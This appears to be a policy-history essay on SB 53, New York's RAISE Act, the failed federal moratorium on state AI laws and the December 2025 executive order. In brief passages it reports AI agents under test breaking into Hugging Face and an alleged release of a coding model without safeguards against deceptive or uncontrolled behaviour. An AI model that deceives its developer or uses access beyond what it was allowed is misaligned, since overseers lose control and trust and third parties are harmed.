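The sponsors won back other provisions besides a shorter deadline. The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, which contains the amendments, requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations, including further disclosure requirements. Large developers must register with the office, identify their main owners and pay for its work. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Bores said the deal had moved the law beyond SB 53 and proved that California's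 law "is not the ceiling on AI safety."

### What compliance in 2026 showed

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so its first year offers some evidence on whether advocates had given up too much. Critics argue that the law mostly requires companies to keep doing what they already did. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill, because the companies already had to follow the same rules in California. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the late changes in both states had turned an early warning system into a record of disasters. This is slightly too strong, since a model's deception of its developer can still require a report before any harm occurs, but the theft of a model's weights has to be reported only after it causes harm.

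The example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, supports the critics. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls its published framework "barebones", with only cursory and general descriptions of how the company reduces risk. The paper concludes that xAI complies with SB 53 and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail xAI's competitors provide.

OpenAI's framework was specific enough for outsiders to accuse the company of breaking it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the framework called for extra protection against deceptive or uncontrolled behavior in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without it. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous"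 and that the protection was necessary only if the model could also act independently over long periods.

The two cases suggest a weakness in laws that hold companies to their own promises. The attorney general can enforce a detailed framework, but a vague one is hard to violate, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. New York requires detail and can write regulations, which could correct this from 2027. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could do so as well as a federal agency.

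Supporters can fairly argue that SB 53 made a difference. A company can no longer quietly abandon its safety policy, and it can be fined for misleading the public about whether it follows the policy. The law allowed the Midas Project to allege a legal breach in its complaint, rather than only criticize a company over a voluntary pledge. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain. Transformer pointed out that published frameworks could help judges and juries decide what reasonable care requires, so some of the liability that advocates dropped from the statute might return through ordinary lawsuits.

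Supporters also had no stronger law available in either state. Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, and Hochul would not accept the June text. The supporters' best argument is that legislators could add to a modest law later, as Illinois did in 2026 by requiring audits.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed what the two states had given up. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the platform. The incident fell outside California's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. New York's June 2025 text would arguably have required a report within 72 hours, because it covered a model acting without a user's request in a way that showed an increased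 risk of critical harm.

A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, it had asked Newsom to let companies comply by signing other agreements.

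## 2024 to 2025: whether state safety bills provoked the federal preemption push

While legislators in California and New York were working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried twice to stop states from regulating AI. Both attempts failed, but the first passed the House, and it threatened state laws on hiring, deepfakes and children's safety as well as the safety bills. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes SB 1047 as "likely a major inspiration" for the effort. If so, the safety groups' campaign for SB 1047, which never took effect, helped put other people's laws at risk.

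The evidence supports only part of the claim that state safety bills provoked the federal preemption push. SB 1047 gave the largest AI companies a strong reason to want Congress to override state law. But complaints about state AI rules predated the bill, and the ban that reached the Senate was much broader than what most of the companies had requested.

### The first proposals, in 2024

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already wanted Congress to limit state AI rules when Wiener introduced SB 1047. In a January 2024 R Street column, *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution*, he complained about a New York proposal to tax employers who replaced workers with software, a New York City rule requiring fairness audits of hiring tools, and a California bill that would have had a state department write standards for AI services.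 He also cited a trade association's finding that the number of state AI bills had risen 440% in a year. He did not mention the outline Wiener had published four months earlier.

On May 29 Thierer proposed in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* that Congress block new AI agencies, licensing schemes and open-ended liability, and override state rules that interfered with a national market. States would keep some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. He argued that a pause would let officials find out which problems were real, while existing laws on civil rights and consumer protection stayed in force. One of his models was a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access.

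He gave two main examples of states going too far. Colorado had just passed a law requiring many businesses to check AI systems for bias, and SB 1047 was advancing in California. Six days later, Thierer (2024) took the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) made a narrower proposal in June in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, with SB 1047 as their main example. They wanted Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models, for example through licensing or mandatory safety standards, but states could still decide how employers used AI in hiring. Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Ball was already one of the best-known critics of SB 1047.

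Their most basic objection was that California's legislature could decide for the whole country how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits, even though most Americans cannot vote in California. No amendment to SB 1047 could have answered this. They also opposed waiting to see whether state rules became too burdensome, because AI companies make investment decisions years in advance.

Ball then helped Brian Chau and Van Lindberg draft a federal bill. "It is not enough to stop SB 1047," Chau wrote on his site, From the New World, arguing that Congress should make such state laws illegal. Their draft presumed that people who misused a model were responsible for the harm, unless they could show that the model itself had failed. It left states free to regulate fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in fields such as medicine. Chau favored this limit because he thought established industries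 liked the existing rules in their fields and would fight any attempt to override them.

In September, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk, an opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) urged Congress to preempt state AI laws. It criticized SB 1047 first, then an Illinois law on AI in hiring.

A bipartisan House task force on AI, which Jay Obernolte helped lead, also considered preemption. In its December 2024 report, the task force called preemption "a tool that Congress could use" but did not propose a ban. In the podcast episode *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), Thierer mainly complained that the members had done too little about the growing number of differing state rules.

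### What the companies asked the White House for

After President Trump took office in January 2025, his administration invited comments on a national AI plan. Just Security compared responses from companies, think tanks and other organizations and found that preemption of state AI laws was a common theme.

In its submission, OpenAI (2025) sought "relief" from 781 proposed state bills. It suggested that companies voluntarily share information with a federal office in return for legal protection, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its example of such rules was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. That reference is the most direct evidence that the bill influenced what a major company wanted from Washington. OpenAI also complained about state laws modeled on European regulation, and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need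 an act of Congress.

Obsolete collected the other requests. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards existed. Andreessen Horowitz wanted a federal law to override state restrictions on model development. Google asked for preemption and a national framework for frontier models. Meta's request was the least specific, covering any state law that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda." Amazon complained about differing state rules but did not explicitly request preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise the subject.

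Most of these requests were about the models themselves, which SB 1047 would have regulated but most state AI laws did not. Unlike a hiring or deepfake law, a frontier safety law applies directly to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. It is therefore reasonable to think that SB 1047 helped turn preemption from a think tank's proposal into an industry priority.

### How the ban got into the budget bill

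In early 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's working group on data privacy asked for comments, including on the growing number of state AI laws. Thierer (2025) replied on April 3 with *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He acknowledged that Congress might be unable to agree on a federal AI law or on which state laws to override, and wrote that a moratorium "offers a way out of this predicament."

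The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws on May 14, 2025, as part of the Republican budget bill. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, had said in March that the United States should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates." On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by one vote.

Republicans had a practical reason to use the budget bill, because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass such a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions comply. A ban on state regulation looked very likely to be removed.

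Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants. The bill added $500 million to a $42.5 billion program that extends internet access to underserved areas, and states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Analysts disagreed about how far Cruz's first text went. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, interprets it as a condition on funding. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025), a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the first text worked as a nationwide ban, and that Cruz tied the ban more firmly to the grants only after the parliamentarian raised concerns.

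The parliamentarian accepted the ban on June 21, to the surprise of lobbyists on both sides, then reopened the question five days later. Cruz's staff revised the text again to make clear that a state would put its share of the $42.5 billion at risk only if it took some of the new $500 million.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a weaker version with Cruz that would have lasted five years instead of ten. It was meant to spare laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and people's rights over their own names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a standard lawyers expected to cause a great deal of litigation. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise. She wanted Congress to pass federal protections for children and online privacy before it stopped states from acting, and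 warned that the ban could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).

Early on July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters had little reason to defend the provision after the compromise collapsed. Cruz voted to remove it too, but soon promised to bring the idea back. Alvarez attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the constraints of the budget process, rather than to near-unanimous opposition to limits on state law.

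### The second attempt, in November

By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering a new attempt at preemption through the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts legislators whose proposals might not pass alone. On November 18, Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. In the summer, only Cruz had spoken of the president's support.

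Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* described a draft executive order, leaked the same week, that criticized Colorado's law on AI bias and California's SB 53 by name. Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and leading Democrats objected to overriding state laws without a bipartisan federal law. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed the renewed effort.

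By December 4, Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) was calling preemption increasingly unlikely to become law. The defense bill went ahead without it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* later noted that the administration had failed to get preemption into two major bills in one year. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws.

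### What each proposal would have blocked

If the supporters of preemption had mainly wanted to stop laws like SB 1047, they would have needed only a narrow ban. Several of them wrote one, but Congress considered a much wider one.

| Proposal | Frontier safety laws | Laws on uses of AI, such as hiring | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer's learning period, May 2024 | Blocked | Many blocked, with some fields left to states | None, and limits on new federal rules |
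| Ball and Rozenshtein, June 2024 | Blocked | Mostly left to states | Possible but not required |
| Chau, Ball and Lindberg's draft, 2024 | Blocked where they resembled SB 1047 | Left to states | A presumption that users are responsible for misuse |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Blocked for participating companies | General request for relief from state bills | Voluntary partnership |
| TechNet, March 2025 | Paused | Not included | National standards, at a later date |
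| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked, except for criminal laws and rules that treated AI like other technology | None |
| Last Senate compromise, June 2025 | Blocked for five years in states that took the new money | Blocked in the same states, with limited exemptions | None |

Haykel examined how the moratorium would have affected existing state laws. He thought it would probably have voided an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in employment and a Utah law that requires businesses to disclose some uses of AI. It might also have reached Texas's general privacy law, because that law lets people opt out of some automated decisions. Republicans had sponsored the Utah and Texas laws. He thought California's and New Hampshire's rules on their own agencies' use of AI would probably have survived.

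The House text had exempted criminal laws, but Cruz's version dropped that exemption. Alvarez said the bill could therefore have blocked a Utah law that treats AI-generated images of child sexual abuse like other child sexual abuse material.

Supporters thought these readings went too far. Frazier and Thierer pointed to the general laws that would still have applied, and noted that courts might read unclear text in the states' favor. They suggested that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen a law covering all automated systems instead of writing one about AI. This is a fair answer for some laws, but not for one aimed at dangers that only frontier models pose, because a neutral law would have no comparable technology to cover.

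No state had a frontier safety law in force when the Senate voted on July 1, so the existing laws that the moratorium would have overridden all dealt with other issues. The advocacy group Public Citizen put their number at more than 200, according to Obsolete.

The broadband condition also made the final version a poor way to block frontier safety bills. The new $500 million would have averaged about $10 million a state, so California and New York could have refused it and kept their laws. The money would have been hardest to refuse for poorer, rural, mostly Republican states, which were already less inclined to regulate AI. Montana and New York, for example, were due to receive similar amounts from the larger program, but Montana's share equaled 22% of its state budget and New York's 0.3%.

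### Whether milder bills eased the pressure

The campaign for preemption grew stronger after Newsom's veto and again after California chose a milder bill, so strict safety bills were probably not driving it. The moratorium came after the veto, and House leaders tried again less than two months after Newsom signed SB 53.

Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported on September 10 that the White House saw SB 53 as one more reason for a federal block on state AI laws, though he named no source. The order that leaked in November supported his account by singling out SB 53. He also described the industry's fear that a modest reporting law would lead to heavier rules. OpenAI had compared the bill to California's environmental review law, which began as a simple requirement and now often delays housing.

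In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accused California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. California, New York and Illinois had passed or were considering frontier safety bills of different strengths, while Colorado's law was about bias. Members of the House Judiciary Committee had held a hearing on AI regulation with "Californication" in its title. Even there, Thierer again cited the warnings of Colorado's governor (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

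Advocates can argue that they had little to gain from moderation, since the White House objected even to a law that mostly required disclosure. Their critics can argue that the advocates should have expected a reaction, since any frontier safety law from a large Democratic state was likely to provoke one. The timing doesn't settle whether the bills provoked the preemption campaign, because Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress in January 2025. That change explains the campaign's growth better than anything in the bills does.

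### Causes that had little to do with the safety groups

Colorado's law was a better example for supporters of preemption than SB 1047, because it had been enacted and the Democratic governor who signed it, Jared Polis, agreed with much of their case. He warned that state-by-state rules would "tamper innovation and deter competition" and asked Congress for a single federal approach. Thierer quoted him in May 2024 and April 2025, and Frazier and Thierer listed him among the moratorium's supporters. This argument would have been just as strong if the safety groups had stayed out of the states entirely.

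The number of state bills would also have been almost the same without the safety bills. Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Only about a dozen of the year's bills were about frontier safety, by MultiState's count. These totals exaggerate the burden on companies, because most bills fail and many of the rest only set up committees or govern a state's own use of AI. Reason counted about 100 AI measures that had passed, in 38 states. When a journalist at Obsolete asked for examples of state laws with incompatible requirements, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, cited 57 definitions of AI but no direct conflict.

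Some supporters of preemption did use frontier safety bills as examples of the problem. Frazier and Thierer argued that New York's RAISE Act and a pending Illinois bill would together impose reporting and audit requirements that could hurt smaller laboratories and start-ups. The RAISE Act was a poor example because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

Members of the House committee had seen state privacy laws multiply while their own bills failed, which gave them a reason to act sooner on AI. Wiener, by contrast, thought California's privacy law showed that a federal standard was not the only workable option, according to Obsolete, and he faulted companies that told states to wait for Washington while lobbying against bills there.

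The budget bill's main effect may have been on the form of the ban. A federal safety standard would have needed detailed negotiations and probably Democratic votes, but Republicans could try to pass a simple prohibition on their own. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected the Byrd rule to stop the ban and told Obsolete that he was "caught off guard" by its progress.

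### Who started it, and how much SB 1047 mattered

The most detailed accounts of the moratorium's origins come from two unnamed sources in Obsolete. One, a political consultant advising groups opposed to the moratorium, described a coordinated effort by technology companies facing AI bills in several states. The consultant said the companies hoped to make legislators elsewhere doubt that their laws would last. The other, a lobbyist, called the moratorium a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz rather than the largest companies. The lobbyist said those companies wanted the same result but worried that asking for it would look greedy.

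These claims are plausible, but they are not entirely consistent, and written records only partly support them. Andreessen Horowitz had asked the White House to override state limits on model development, a much narrower measure than a ban on nearly all state AI laws. Van Beek said on the record that the firm and other technology lobbyists were "certainly pushing" preemption. He thought the idea had gained ground with the House task force's report and then with the administration's request for comments. He lobbied against the moratorium for an AI safety group, so he might have had reason to play down the role of safety bills, but his dates match the documents.

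There is better evidence that large companies backed the ban once it existed. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was promoting it. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, planned a seven-figure advertising campaign in support. Chris Lehane of OpenAI publicly endorsed preemption, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because it offered no federal policy in place of the state laws.

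Thierer was asking Congress to limit state AI laws before SB 1047 existed, and he cited Colorado first when he proposed the moratorium, so it is too strong to say that the bill inspired the idea. But it was the main target of two narrower proposals in 2024 and the example OpenAI named in its 2025 request. Without the bill, Republicans would probably still have considered preemption, though the largest AI companies might have put less effort into supporting them. Republicans had hundreds of other state bills to complain about and a sympathetic president.

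The safety groups therefore bear some responsibility for the industry's interest in preemption but much less for the breadth of the moratorium. Ball, Chau and Lindberg had shown how to override SB 1047 without touching state laws on hiring or deepfakes, but members of Congress chose to go further.

### How the ban's breadth united its opponents

Chau had predicted that a ban on state rules for particular uses of AI would draw too much opposition, and he was largely right about the moratorium. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general warned that it would block laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, automated scam calls and algorithms that set rents. Demand Progress, a technology policy advocacy group, organized more than 140 civil society organizations against it. Republican governors also objected, and DeSantis cited the child-safety rules for AI he had signed in Florida.

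The consultant who spoke to Obsolete described two kinds of Republican legislators who opposed the ban. Some, like Josh Hawley, distrusted special treatment for large technology companies, and others were defending their states' powers. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia combined a states' rights argument with a fear of "skynet," the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. She said she would vote against the budget bill if the Senate returned it with the moratorium. The bill had passed the House by one vote the first time, so party leaders had to take her threat seriously.

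Few of these opponents were primarily concerned about catastrophic risk, and far fewer of them would probably have opposed a ban limited to frontier safety laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not oppose preemption in principle. Haykel accepted that a single federal rule could lower costs for small companies, but objected to removing state protections before Congress had written federal ones.

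The moratorium may also have made national Democrats less willing to fight individual state bills. Pelosi and her colleagues had helped defeat SB 1047 in 2024. The consultant said supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that New York's senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, would put similar pressure on Hochul, but that a Republican campaign against all state AI laws made it awkward for Democrats to attack one. This is one anonymous person's view. Neither senator had taken a position on the RAISE Act when Obsolete published its account, and Hochul eventually weakened the bill anyway.

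The defeat changed what supporters of preemption thought they could pass. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, writing during the attempt to pass preemption through the defense bill, concluded that any new moratorium would probably need to include substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing. Obernolte had made a similar point at a conference in February 2025, saying "We can't preempt something with nothing," according to Obsolete. Three months later, the House voted to preempt state laws without a federal policy to replace them.

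## December 2025 to spring 2026: what the executive order did to state bills

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, soon after Republicans in Congress dropped their second attempt at preemption. The order told federal officials to sue states, look for grants to withhold and draft the preemption statute that Congress had not passed, but it could not cancel any state law. White House pressure probably stopped one frontier safety bill, in Utah, while New York and Illinois enacted similar bills.

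### What the order told officials to do

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, corrected headlines suggesting that Trump had preempted state AI laws. Federal statutes override state law, but an executive order is not a statute, and a federal agency's rule can override state law only where Congress has given the agency that power. The order can bind only federal officials, though some control money that states want.

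In his executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected that differing state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some regulate businesses outside the state. He set a goal of a "minimally burdensome" national policy and assigned seven tasks.

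| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a review that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states with those laws ineligible for some remaining broadband money | 90 days |
| All agencies | Consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants | None |
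| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce review |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful output | 90 days |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

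The recommendation to Congress could not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, on most aspects of data centers, or on a state government's own use of AI. Bullock points out that these exemptions apply only to the recommendation. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of one.

Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination is the only state law the order mentions. The draft that leaked in November had also criticized SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion," but the final text left out both. Bullock thought the change lowered the chance that officials would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

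Bullock expected the threat to grants to influence state legislatures more than the lawsuits would. The threat covered an estimated $21 billion or more in federal broadband money that states would not spend on building networks. As with the Senate's version of the moratorium, he expected it to work better on smaller Republican states than on California and New York, which were more likely to pass frontier safety laws.

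Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline and had still not published its review on April 29 (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline both depended on that review. For much of the 2026 legislative season, legislators therefore had no official list showing whether a bill put their state's money at risk. The uncertainty may have worried cautious legislators, but without a list, federal pressure came mostly through individual letters, calls and lawsuits.

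### Utah: a Republican bill that never got a vote

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, which closely followed SB 53. Its main addition was a child protection plan. According to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), developers would have had to publish this plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use.

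A Utah House committee approved HB 286 by 8 to 0 on January 27. On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, which postponed the vote. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo gave no legal argument. The full House never voted on the bill and struck its enacting clause on March 6, according to PRIA's legislative tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

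The memo cannot have caused the first postponement, because it came a week afterward. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on February 15, reported that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him not to proceed. The postponement falls within that period. An unnamed source told Axios that one official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

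Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, gave the best public evidence that the pressure mattered. He said he understood some of the administration's concerns about a state writing rules that touched on national security, and that the House would keep studying the bill (Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Utah's Republican leaders also had their own objection, that regulating AI development might drive companies abroad. Fiefia maintained that his bill did not regulate development, since it asked companies only to publish their plans and report incidents.

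The White House never publicly explained its national security concern. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, mentioned the concern to KUER but did not elaborate when asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). OpenAI had also cited national security when it opposed SB 1047, but the argument is less persuasive against a bill that mostly required what the same companies already had to do in California.

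For the same reason, the bill would have added little to the patchwork. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the bill, notes that Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had praised Governor Hochul for bringing New York's RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Fiefia had based his bill on SB 53 and still met complete opposition. Axios suggested this was because matching disclosure laws in California and Utah might have become a national standard in practice just as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption. If the White House wanted Congress to replace state rules with something lighter, a Republican copy of California's law was a bigger obstacle than an unusual bill that no other state would follow.

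Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, also a Republican, responded that "regulation should be left to the states." The legislature continued with other AI bills, and the House passed one by Fiefia on companion chatbots. That bill would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, and would have banned content promoting suicide or self-harm. The House shelved Fiefia's frontier safety bill, which addressed catastrophic risk, even though it also covered child safety.

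### What the White House asked Congress to override

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. The administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed undue burdens, and specifically to stop states from regulating AI development, which it considered an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The framework would also have barred states from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models.

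Under the White House proposal, states would have kept their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI. The proposal was closer to Ball and Rozenshtein's 2024 proposal than to the 2025 moratorium because it focused on the models themselves. It was slightly broader than theirs, since the White House also wanted to limit state rules that burdened the use of AI for otherwise lawful activities.

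The narrower proposal was in one way more dangerous for advocates of frontier safety laws, because it was less of a threat to some of their allies against the moratorium. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers directly, so they were obvious candidates for preemption. The White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and proposed no comparable federal duties to replace the two laws.

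The framework had no legal force. Bullock had predicted that Congress would probably not enact whatever the White House recommended, because it rarely enacts even bills a president supports. The bills that members of Congress introduced that summer went further toward federal safety rules.

### Colorado: a lawsuit and a milder law

Colorado's 2024 law, which did not address catastrophic risk, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. Companies using such systems also had to run risk management programs and assess the systems' effects.

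Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and denied equal protection. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on the equal protection claim. It objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting systems designed to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation.

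LexBlog attributed the intervention to the new task force. But Cooper and colleagues noted that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, and that its complaint did not discuss interstate commerce, the first legal ground listed in Trump's order. They still thought the intervention could well have resulted from the order.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement of the state's 2024 AI law, and a federal magistrate judge approved the arrangement in late April. On May 14 Governor Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the law and replaced it with a milder one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the change. The new law drops companies' duty of care to prevent discrimination and their obligation to assess a system's impact. Companies must tell people when an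 automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

The order probably had a limited effect on Colorado's decision to replace its 2024 AI law. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had worked on a revision since then. They had already postponed the law to June 30, 2026, so they faced a deadline whether or not anyone sued. Polis had also supported the 2025 moratorium, so Washington did not need to persuade him. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the change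 partly to xAI's suit and industry opposition. The Justice Department joined the suit only three weeks before Polis signed the replacement, so its involvement may have strengthened the case for a rewrite that was already under way.

The milder law did not end the dispute. Weiser had agreed not to enforce any replacement passed in the same session until 14 days after the judge ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, although the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

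On July 1, almost four months after its deadline, the FTC proposed a policy statement on when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's output. The proposal (FTC, 2026) used Colorado's AI act as its example, although Governor Polis had signed the act's repeal in May. Its argument barely applies to SB 53, which does not require companies to change what their models say.

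### Why federal lawyers may have left SB 53 alone

The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Bullock had already explained why such a case would be difficult. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that laws like the RAISE Act burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit the states that pass them. The firm relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court rejected an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there.

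To win on that basis, the department would have to persuade a judge that a frontier safety law does little for safety. Bullock considers this a policy judgment that the Court's 2023 pork decision leaves mainly to legislatures, and notes that the *Pike* opinion distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety regulation. The order also suggested arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, but few federal AI regulations existed for state laws to conflict with.

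The First Amendment may offer challengers a better chance. Trump had told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information, and disclosure is the main requirement of SB 53. A lawsuit xAI filed in December 2025 to block another California law, on transparency about AI training data, may show how judges will treat such claims. A district court refused a preliminary injunction, and by April 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit appeals court. A victory for xAI there could encourage a challenge to SB 53.

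The department's other known intervention, in August 2026, also backed xAI, this time in its challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused an injunction in September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes this mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether such bans are constitutional. xAI appealed.

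In both cases a company had sued first and could describe how the law burdened it. Frontier developers had less reason to sue over SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and Meta had called a "positive step," according to Model Republic. The concessions that advocates made in 2025 may therefore have protected the law from legal challenge as well as helped it pass.

### How many frontier safety bills the order stopped

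State legislators kept regulating AI after the executive order. In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that they were doing so increasingly, with bills on chatbots, employers and the prevention of catastrophes. Their bills were narrower than before, but Levy attributes this to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader ones. In December, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, described state AI regulation as still expanding, with interest from both parties (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

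Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case of the White House blocking a frontier safety bill. Bills that the order weakened are harder to find. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, but she had her own reasons to want a law that matched California's SB 53, and she still signed the act eight days after Trump's order. New York's March amendments left it stricter than SB 53 in places, and Illinois went further in July.

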